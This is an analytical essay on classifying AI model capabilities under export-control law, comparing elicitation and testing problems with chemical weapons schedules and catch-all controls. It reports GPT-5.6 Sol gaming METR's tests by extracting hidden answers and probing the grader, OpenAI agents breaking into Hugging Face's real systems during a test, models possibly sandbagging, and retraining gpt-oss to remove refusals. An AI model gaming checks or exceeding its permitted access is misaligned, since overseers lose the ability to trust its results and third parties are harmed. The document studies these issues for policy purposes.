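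Suppose a government lists any model that can complete this attack in at least half of its attempts, using any elicitation method (prompts, tools, further training or more run-time computing) that costs up to $100,000. The entry covers a model M if:

there is a method e such that cost(e) ≤ $100,000 and score(M, e) ≥ 50%

Finding one method that elicits a listed capability within the budget shows that a model is on the list. To show that a model is off the list, a developer would have to rule out every such method, but it can try only some of them. Failing to elicit the capability is therefore weak evidence that no untried method would work, whereas a negative laboratory test for thiodiglycol nearly settles whether a sample contains it.

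The government could make the testing finite by naming the methods a test may use. An exporter could then complete the classification, as a machine-tool maker can, but the customer would be free to use other methods on the model. The government could instead require the test to cover every method known on the day it is run. That would reflect the real danger more closely, but the result would go out of date whenever someone published a better method.

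Positive results need checking too. A model may pass because its training data contained the answers. OpenAI had this worry about Astra, a model it tested in the summer of 2026, which scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a web browser component, that had become public only between June and August.

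A genuine pass also proves only that the model can pass that test. The AISI network has no defenders watching it, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore declined to say whether Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the simulated attack, could break into a well-defended network. A pass can prove that a model meets a list entry naming the simulated attack, but an entry naming attacks on hardened targets requires evidence from such targets.

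### What ten failures leave open

Suppose a model fails a test ten times in a row. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent. More runs lower this ceiling, but slowly. The last column of the table shows how many tries someone would need for at least an even chance of one success if the true rate were at the ceiling.

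| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate not excluded at 95% confidence | Tries needed for an even chance of success at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 7 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 24 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 70 |

An attacker at the ceiling thus needs only about a quarter as many tries as the tester made, however many that was. Whether a low success rate matters depends on the consequences of each failure for the attacker. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenAI, studied the company's open-weight model gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each puzzle to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. A well-funded attacker searching published source code for flaws could afford that many tries, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably give an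 intruder away.

These ceilings apply only to the method tested. A thousand failed runs with badly chosen software would give a precise estimate of how the model performs with that software, but wouldn't show what it could do with better software.

### The software around the model

Most tests require a program called a harness, which gives the model the task, carries out the actions it outputs and determines how much of its earlier work remains available to it. Two harnesses produced very different results for GPT-6 Astra, the released version of Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other on the same day in September 2026.

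With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of losing them. The gap between the two depends on the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

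| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a list entry had set its threshold at 70 percent, the choice of harness alone would have decided the model's classification. A spending limit would not have helped, because the run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000 and the run that scored 62.7 percent cost about $26,000. A tester also could not have assumed that more effort always improves the score, since the model did worse at low effort than at none with the Standard harness.

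OpenAI had reported a similar effect about five weeks earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent without retraining.

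OpenAI wanted a higher score, so it had a reason to look for what was holding the model back. A developer facing an export control would want a lower score and could defend the weaker harness as the neutral one. The test used puzzle games, which are not hazardous, and the gap may be smaller on other tests. Still, ARC Prize's figures show how much a careful tester can underestimate a model, even with a reasonable harness.

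Test results also depend on how many tokens a model may process. For one set of security tasks, AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this cap understates what the models can do. Under the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. In the simulated network attacks, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

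### Scoring rules

Testers can also disagree about what counts as a success. METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its trial submissions to find out how METR would check the final one.

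METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

If a list entry covered models with a time horizon of at least 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be off the list under METR's usual rule and on it under either of the others. Regulators can choose a rule in advance, but the right choice depends on the hazard. Breaking into the grading system does not show that a model can do the assigned programming task, but it does show some skill at breaking into systems, which an entry on hacking might well be meant to cover.

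METR still believed that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research work, partly because of evidence from outside its own test. This evidence included other scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. Classification officers may need to combine evidence in the same way. Exporters would then find the result harder to predict than when they compare a machine's measured precision with a number on a control list.

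### Later versions and added techniques

Developers often keep training a model after they have given a copy to testers. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. The earlier one took over the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete "Cooling Tower", a harder test involving an attack on industrial control systems. The later one took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

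An official applying the imagined entry's threshold of half the attempts might have listed the newer version but not the earlier one. Ten runs of each are too few to justify either decision. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent for 3 successes in 10 and from about 26 to 88 percent for 6 in 10, so both include 50 percent. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still get at least six by chance about 18 percent of the time. The completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement. AISI concluded that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model, even without a new release, so an entry would have to specify which changes require a new test.

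Users can also improve a model that its developer has finished with. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, examined 14 techniques for doing this, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. To compare techniques that help with different tasks, they calculated a compute-equivalent gain:

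compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that would have been needed to reach the same score without the technique. Most gains (C′/C) were above 5 and some were above 20, while any further training typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine with about 0.1 percent of its training compute. It then scored higher on tests of facts and mathematics than GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much compute to train.

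A technique with a gain of 5 would let a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations match an unaided model trained with 10^26 on the test in question. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also cautioned that most techniques help only with particular kinds of task.

Developers have since built some of these techniques into their models, especially step-by-step reasoning, so the 2023 figures do not show how much a user could add today. Newer results vary. Two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle games. But Wallace and colleagues found that letting gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and taking the most common answer gave no improvement. An official therefore cannot assume that a standard allowance, such as a factor of five, will suit every model and task.

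### Further training of released weights

Ordinary testing differs most from real use when anyone can download a model's weights and train them further. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker might achieve. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, at least $1 million for computing and the ability to collect specialist data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

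The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning. In one stage they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, as well as laboratory procedures with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

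The further training greatly raised the model's score on one set of written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained model beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent. A classification based on the released version would have recorded no ability. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

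The hacking results hardly changed, because the original model had not been refusing these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Other methods of drawing out hacking ability added at most four percentage points. Neither gpt-oss nor o3, a closed OpenAI model the team used for comparison, could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

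Overall, the retrained gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, the level under Critical in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

This is close to the strongest negative evidence available, because few attackers could match the team's training methods. But Wallace and colleagues list reasons why they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The company conducting the test also wanted to release the model.

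Chinese organisations have since proposed making such tests routine. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that testing before an open release must include training the model further for harmful purposes. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models. They also want testers to consider what happens when users edit the weights directly, compress the model or merge it with another. They say such tests give tighter upper bounds on the worst case than ordinary tests do. But no finite set of tests gives a true upper bound, because an attacker may find a method that the testers missed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more cautious and says it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

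A developer may have better grounds for claiming that a model lacks a capability if it never trained the model on the relevant knowledge. The Singapore document cites research in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than safeguards added after training did. The developer could show a licensing officer its filtering records to support a negative classification. Unlike failed tests, the records would give a reason to expect the model to lack the capability.

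However, the records would have to show that the filtering was thorough. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount used from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Tse and colleagues also note that a user can give a filtered model the missing documents at run time. Some dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, draw on ordinary skills that no developer would want to filter out.

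Models may also detect that they are being tested, or perform below their real ability, and repeating the same test might not reveal this.

### Requiring a best effort

Regulators could respond by specifying how hard a tester must try before a failure counts. Such a standard would set the tools, token budget, number of runs, scoring rule and amount of further training, and would require testers to check the records of failed runs for fixable problems. An official could then check whether the developer had followed the procedure, but the result would still show only how hard the tester had tried. OpenAI accepts this limit. Its policy, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

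A best effort to find a model's maximum ability is expensive. OpenAI could afford to spend as much as the attacker Wallace and colleagues assumed, but that sum could exceed a small developer's entire budget. Running ARC Prize's cheaper test of Astra a hundred times would cost about $1.9 million. A best effort also makes results harder to compare over time, because the tester would change the procedure whenever a better one appeared. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap so that it can compare this year's models with last year's using a fixed procedure.

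The tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI had to make a more harmful version of gpt-oss to find out how harmful the model could become, and then had to keep that version secure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A legal duty to elicit dangerous capabilities as fully as possible would need rules for isolating the tests and for protecting or destroying the models they produce.

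### Adding a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting below the capability level that regulators consider hazardous. This margin allows for capabilities that the tests missed. For example, if regulators consider a score of 60 percent dangerous, the list entry might cover every model that scores at least 40 percent.

Tse and colleagues want a wider margin for open-weight models because the developer cannot watch how people use them or withdraw them later. A skilled team that removes a model's safeguards can publish the modified model for people who lack the skill to remove them. The threshold therefore has to reflect what the most capable users could get the model to do, even if ordinary users are the main concern.

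It is hard to know how wide the margin should be. At maximum effort, a margin of 36 points would have covered the difference between ARC Prize's two harnesses. At low effort, the margin would have needed to exceed 80 points, which would put nearly every model on the list.

Widening a control brings models under it earlier. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks the best models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, though newer models have since exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, halving a threshold based on task length would bring the best models under control 4.7 months sooner, whether or not the gap between test results and real-world performance was that large. During those months, developers would lose sales, and security teams abroad would lose access to tools that could help find flaws in their own systems.

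### Classifying a model before the answer is known

A government can also classify a model as hazardous while the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic did this voluntarily in May 2025, when it placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its rules for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, but it "could not rule out" the need because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on the most relevant tests. It kept the option of removing the protections if later testing showed that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold.

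OpenAI's decision on Astra had larger consequences. OpenAI says its policy requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released, and also during development for a Critical model. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in the unfinished Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, isolated the test environments and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

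The tests continued during the delay. Experts gave Astra a well-defended web browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. In one attack, opening a file in the browser was enough to let the attacker run commands on the computer. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

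The uncertainty ended after only 25 days, when a clear positive result showed that the precaution was justified. If the experts had found nothing, OpenAI would have had the harder task of deciding how many failed attempts were enough to lift the restrictions. A precautionary classification can easily become permanent because the developer has to show that the model lacks the capability before removing it.

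The burden on OpenAI is hard to isolate. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it expected its new safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. It also held back a large training run until 28 August, but that delay followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. A company can accept such delays and interruptions for a few weeks when it controls the tests and the timetable, but an exporter waiting for a government to decide could lose a contract and would want a right of appeal.

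"Cannot rule out" is also too loose to be a legal test by itself. When a model fails a test, an untried method might still succeed, so an official could say it of almost any capable model. Both companies acted on more specific evidence, namely strong results on tests related to the hazard. A list entry could work the same way, with a lower score that triggers a temporary classification and a higher one that confirms it. This would combine precaution with a safety margin, though regulators would still have to decide how wide to make the margin when setting the lower score.

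Export law already has temporary classifications. The American entry for satellite-image software expired after a year unless BIS renewed it, so the government had to act to keep the control in place. With a similar time limit for AI models, developers would not have to prove that a model lacks a listed capability, because officials would have to produce new evidence or let the control lapse. A year may be too long, given that open models have recently matched closed ones within months. The time limit would also need an exception for developers that refuse to test, since they could otherwise wait for the control to end. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that capability rules reward developers for not knowing what their models can do would apply here too.

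A temporary control on model weights is useful only if it begins before the developer publishes them. Tse and colleagues describe how the release of GLM-5.3 left time for such a control. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through an online service, and the developer published the full weights only after the safety tests were complete. Each stage gave outsiders time to find methods the developer had missed, while the developer could still act on their findings.

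## Naming the hazardous capabilities in advance

Even if testers could measure any capability exactly, a government would still have to decide which capabilities to list. Doing this in advance may be impossible, because hazardous tasks consist largely of ordinary tasks, new hazards appear after officials write the list, and a model can supply information about items that no list contains.

### Ordinary skills and harmful tasks

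Someone looking for flaws in a program might read its source code, notice that it never checks the length of a certain input, and write a file that makes the program crash. Maintainers and attackers both need these skills. Their work differs only afterwards, when the maintainer adds the missing check, while the attacker turns the crash into control of the computer, gets the file to a victim and tries to stay hidden. Even then their work overlaps to some extent, as Wassenaar's members found with intrusion software.

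An entry for "finding software flaws" would cover every model that is good at programming. But an entry can instead name a whole attack, such as the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI uses to test models. Few legitimate users need a model to carry out such an attack on a company that has not agreed to it. Chemical lists likewise name the compound thiodiglycol, but not the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and sulphur in it.

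Controlling a listed AI capability differs from controlling a listed chemical because a developer cannot separate the skill of attacking computers from the skill of programming. The developer has to rely on safeguards such as refusals and account checks, which stop working once the model's weights are released. A government can still name a hazardous capability that depends on ordinary skills, but the resulting control will also restrict a great deal of harmless work.

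### Hazards that appear later

The broad categories of concern have changed little. In October 2023 the American executive order on AI singled out three: evasion of human control, powerful automated hacking, and help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names versions of the same three and adds harmful manipulation.

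OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, already tracked persuasion, which the company dropped as a tracked category in April 2025. The two lists differ because their writers disagreed about which risks to include, not because one group overlooked manipulation.

Detailed entries go out of date faster, sometimes without any change in the model. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a temporary working group, describes the growth of cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers submit online. It cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running them. A customer who also used AI planning software could in principle design a complex molecule and have the laboratory make it, without handling the ingredients or the equipment. The group warns that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may then give only a partial picture.

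Whether a capability belongs on the list depends on assumptions about what users can do with the model's help, and somebody has to keep checking those assumptions. For example, an official might decide not to list a model's written synthesis plans because few users have the laboratory skill to follow them. That decision could become wrong as soon as a cloud laboratory opens that does not check its customers.

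### Chemicals that no list contains

In 2021 the organisers of an arms control conference in Spiez, Switzerland, invited the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. Its researchers, including Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, had never considered the question. To prepare, they ran an experiment, which they published in 2022 with two arms control specialists.

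The company's software proposed new molecules and normally penalised any that it predicted to be toxic. For the experiment, the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that within hours the software had generated 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even more toxic. The company did not make any of the molecules.

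*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a system, but not that the new molecules were toxic, since nobody tested them. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, add that any of these chemicals would still be a chemical weapon if somebody used it as one. They also note that chemists already know how to make the traditional agents, so a weapons programme would find those easier to make than new ones. Cédric Invernizzi co-wrote both this paper and the one on the experiment.

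The result is troubling for anyone writing a list, even if most of the predictions were wrong. Lawfare quotes an estimate that more than 10^60 molecules are possible, while the OPCW's 2024 reference work contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals. Nearly all the unlisted molecules are presumably harmless or impractical to make, but nobody can check them one by one.

In March 2026, the OPCW working group similarly found that thousands of potential relatives of known chemical warfare agents might be about as lethal and still fall outside current controls. It also warned of "blind spots" where someone could make a known agent from precursors not on the schedules. The group recommended that the OPCW explore using AI tools to map these chemicals and routes itself, so that it can prepare for them. Members could also use such predictions to identify chemicals to consider when they next amend the schedules.

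The group also recommended that the OPCW keep an up-to-date record of companies that offer AI software for planning syntheses, paying special attention to products that anyone can use without verification. The OPCW should also list signs of misuse that national authorities can look for, such as unusual patterns of queries. The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so the OPCW can warn these companies but not license them.

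If the mapping project catalogues the most dangerous unlisted chemicals, the catalogue would be useful to a weapons programme, so the OPCW would have a strong reason to keep it confidential. But exporters cannot comply with a list entry they are not allowed to read. A broad entry for a whole chemical family partly avoids this problem, because it covers thousands of substances without identifying the most dangerous ones.

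A government could instead list the ability to design highly toxic molecules, without naming any molecules. The difficulty with ordinary skills would arise again, because drug developers predict toxicity in order to reject dangerous candidates. A program's classification could also change within a day. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used ordinary drug-discovery software, but by the end of the day an official could have argued that someone had modified it to design weapons.

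### Treating answers as the listed item

Export law already controls some information because of its content, regardless of who wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American law therefore covers a model's answer whenever it contains the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The article comes from members of the Law Reform Institute, which tested models from four leading American developers with the help of an expert on munitions controls. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapons. The testers asked plain questions without trying to get around the models' safeguards, but they did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

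On this view, the company that develops a closed model and offers it to the public is the exporter, because the user is the recipient. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

The company could reply that its model learned from public documents, and that published information is exempt. Just Security gives several reasons this argument might fail. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. American weapons rules also recognise only certain channels of publication, such as libraries and bookshops, so a fact from a website may not qualify. An answer to one customer is not a publication, because the public never sees it.

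The legal argument is persuasive, but it would require officials or developers to classify answers that do not exist yet. A compliance officer can read an engineer's email about correcting a milling machine for heat before it is sent, but a model writes its answer only after the customer has asked. If a customer enters a week of measurements from a machine with a repeatability of 1.5 micrometres and asks how to reach 0.9, the answer could be required technology for a listed machine, even though nobody at the company had ever thought about that machine. The answer could also be wrong, in which case it would not be responsible for any controlled performance. Finding out might take a workshop and several weeks.

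Just Security estimates that even an expert with the text in front of them typically takes hours to classify it. The legal outcome also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. A company might need no licence to give an answer to a Canadian in Canada. Giving the same answer to a South African in the United States could be a deemed export, and giving it to a Russian in Russia could be illegal.

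Developers cannot reliably classify each answer as the model writes it. If they block every subject that export law touches, engineers and students lose much of what makes the model useful. If they neither classify answers nor block subjects, they may be breaking the law.

A regulator who wants to rule on a model before it goes on sale has to classify every answer it might give, which amounts to classifying its capabilities. Existing control list entries would at least provide subjects to test, such as whether a model can explain how to make a particular guidance component. But there are thousands of these subjects, and the paper advises agencies not to pursue them all. It recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies, more flexible ones for ordinary dual-use items, and some allowance for what foreign models can already provide.

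### The case for a short list

A list can be useful without being complete, because only a few kinds of misuse could plausibly kill thousands of people or shut down a country's power supply. If biological and chemical weapons and major cyberattacks account for most of that risk, a list of three or four subjects could cover most of what a government fears. Testers could also examine each subject thoroughly, which they could not do for hundreds.

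The broad categories have been stable since 2023, which supports this view only weakly. No AI-enabled catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check what share of the risk a list covers, and the people who write lists choose from hazards they can already imagine. An entry for hacking would have covered the skill that OpenAI's agents used to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody could have predicted from it that the agents would use that skill on a real company during a test.

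Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET explains that those who do must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also identify any other systemic risks their model poses. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how a developer compiles its own list from broad types of risk, including risks to public health, public security and fundamental rights. The paper's examples range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes.

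Under the code's text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers should settle doubtful cases in good faith by considering the probability and severity of the harm. They should also consider where research is heading. Each developer divides at least some risks into tiers of its own design and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far. These estimates give officials some warning of growing hazards, but only of those the developer has thought to track.

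The companies that signed the code are still working out how to do this. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that at one meeting with the European Commission they discussed combining their forecasts into an industry-wide view and ways to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. On 17 July 2026 they considered how information about real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information might reveal an unlisted hazard, but only after customers had the model.

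A duty to search for unlisted risks suits a law that regulates developers, because an official can check whether a company searched seriously even if it missed something. It suits an export licence less well, because an exporter with a customer waiting needs to know whether the model is on the list now.

### How precise an entry can be

Because the code leaves the tiers to developers, much of the detail is in their own policies. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers models that could significantly help with novel weapons, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

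The table compares these thresholds with two entries from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Entry | What it covers | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Thiodiglycol, Schedule 2 | One substance | Whether the substance has this structure |
| The sarin family, Schedule 1 | More than 3,500 substances | Whether the substance fits the described pattern |
| CB-1 | Help with known weapons | How much help is significant, what training is basic and what damage is catastrophic |
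| CB-2 | Help with novel weapons | How much help is significant, whether the weapon is novel and how much damage it could do |

The sarin entry is broad, but precise enough that a chemist can decide whether any given molecule belongs to it. CB-1 is much less precise. Its wording resembles the guidelines that governments consult in choosing a schedule for a chemical, except that Anthropic has to apply it again to each new model.

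Even the word "significantly" can be defined in ways that produce very different rules. Suppose volunteers attempt two harmless laboratory tasks that require some of the same skills as making a weapon, and half may use a model while the rest may use only a search engine. The model raises the success rate from 40 to 60 percent on the easier task and from 1 to 4 percent on the harder one. It helps significantly only on the easier task if that means adding at least 10 percentage points, but only on the harder task if it means at least doubling the success rate.

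The comparison group matters as much as the rule. If the other volunteers could also use a free open-weight model, their success rate on the easier task might be 55 percent instead of 40, and the new model would add only 5 percentage points. The new model's classification would then depend on what else people could download that year, which makes sense for foreign availability but is strange in a measure of danger.

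The line between known and novel weapons is also unclear. Many of the molecules in the 2021 experiment resembled VX, a known nerve agent that the software also generated. A chemist might call a close relative of VX a minor variation, while a customs laboratory with no reference data for it might call it new. The Convention's family entries resolve this for the chemicals they cover, but nobody has found a similar way to describe variations on a capability.

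Regulators could make CB-1 more precise by specifying the volunteers' training, the tasks, the tools the comparison group may use and what improvement counts. Two officials would then be more likely to reach the same answer, but a model that helped with a different step in making a weapon could fall outside the entry.

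## Covering what no list names, and deciding licences

Chemical lists have gaps like this too. Governments address them by adding rules based on what someone intends to do with an item, rather than by making the lists ever longer. The broadest such rule is the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion. Export laws have narrower ones, called catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item when there is reason to suspect a dangerous end use.

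### The general purpose criterion

The criterion is part of the definition of a chemical weapon in Article II of the Convention, as published by the OPCW. The definition starts with "toxic chemicals and their precursors", terms broad enough to cover chemicals that nobody has made yet.

The definition then makes an exception for chemicals "intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that this makes prohibition the default. The holder of a toxic chemical needs a permitted purpose, and there are four kinds:

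- peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a weapon, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions* explains that this objective test guards against abuse of the test of intent. A textile printer can justify holding a few tonnes of thiodiglycol, but not a few hundred tonnes or any amount of sarin. An inspector can therefore challenge a claimed purpose without proving the holder's intent.

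The definition also covers munitions and equipment designed to release toxic chemicals. Each part counts separately, so an empty shell built to carry sarin is a chemical weapon. Similarly, a plant can count as a chemical weapons production facility even if the chemical made in the final stage of its production line is on no schedule. This happens if the chemical could serve as a weapon and the country has no permitted use for more than one tonne of it a year.

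The schedules, by contrast, only determine what must be declared and inspected, and the OPCW's annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The distinction mattered in March 2018, when attackers in England used a Novichok nerve agent on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. Members did not add Novichoks to the schedules until 2019, but the ban already covered the attack. Costanzi (2023), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*, counts the general purpose criterion among the treaty's main strengths and notes that some Novichok agents are still not on any schedule. According to The Trench, Russia tends to stress the schedules rather than the criterion, which has affected its position on chlorine.

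Banning a purpose does not stop someone with that purpose from getting the chemical. The world produces more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, and Syria could still buy it legally after joining the Convention in 2013. Costanzi cites a count of 311 chemical attacks there between then and 2019, most of them with chlorine. To stop a shipment before anyone is hurt, an exporter or official has to suspect the buyer.

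### Catch-all controls

Writing for CSET in 2023, Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export controls, trace American catch-all controls to the early 1990s, when the government wanted to regulate widely available goods that could still help a weapons programme. These goods stay off the list, and most buyers never need a licence for them.

The American rule for chemical and biological weapons is BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*. Separate sections cover nuclear uses and missiles. The European Union covers all of these, along with some conventional military uses, in one article of its dual-use regulation.

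| | US rule on chemical and biological weapons | EU rule on unlisted items |
|---|---|---|
| End uses that trigger it | Designing, making, storing or maintaining the weapons anywhere in the world, or building a whole plant for listed precursors outside Australia Group countries | Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and missiles that can carry them; military use in a country under an arms embargo; parts for military goods that somebody exported illegally |
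| If the exporter knows of such a use | The exporter needs a licence | The exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
| If the exporter only suspects it | "Knowledge" includes having reason to know | Each member state decides whether suspicion is enough |
| If the government suspects it | BIS can tell the exporter that a licence is required | The authority can do the same |

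The EU has a further catch-all for surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

BIS says that knowledge in American export law "encompasses more than positive knowledge". An exporter also has knowledge of a prohibited use if they see a high probability of it or deliberately avoid finding out. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, or red flags. A customer may refuse to say what a product is for, turn down the usual installation and training, or give a freight company as the final address. In one of BIS's examples, a small bakery orders sophisticated computers. An exporter who sees a red flag has to find an innocent explanation before shipping, even though the flag does not prove anything.

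A government may know things about a buyer that the exporter could not discover. BIS can then send an "is informed" letter to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, or for any export of certain items to a particular customer. For chemical and biological weapons, the BIS rule requires an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be used in a weapons programme or diverted to one. A senior official can give the notice by telephone and confirm it in writing within two working days. This is much faster than amending a list, and the government does not have to publish its intelligence. However, the letter binds only the company that receives it. A competitor could keep selling to the same buyer until it received its own letter or noticed the danger itself. An exporter also cannot treat the absence of a letter as clearance, because it must act on its own knowledge whether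 or not BIS has written.

European practice is less uniform because national authorities issue the licences and enforce the rules. Bromley and Brockmann (2024), in *A Tale of Two Systems*, note that member states interpret some provisions differently and may go beyond them, so a company may need a licence on mere suspicion in one state but not in another.

### A licence application from start to finish

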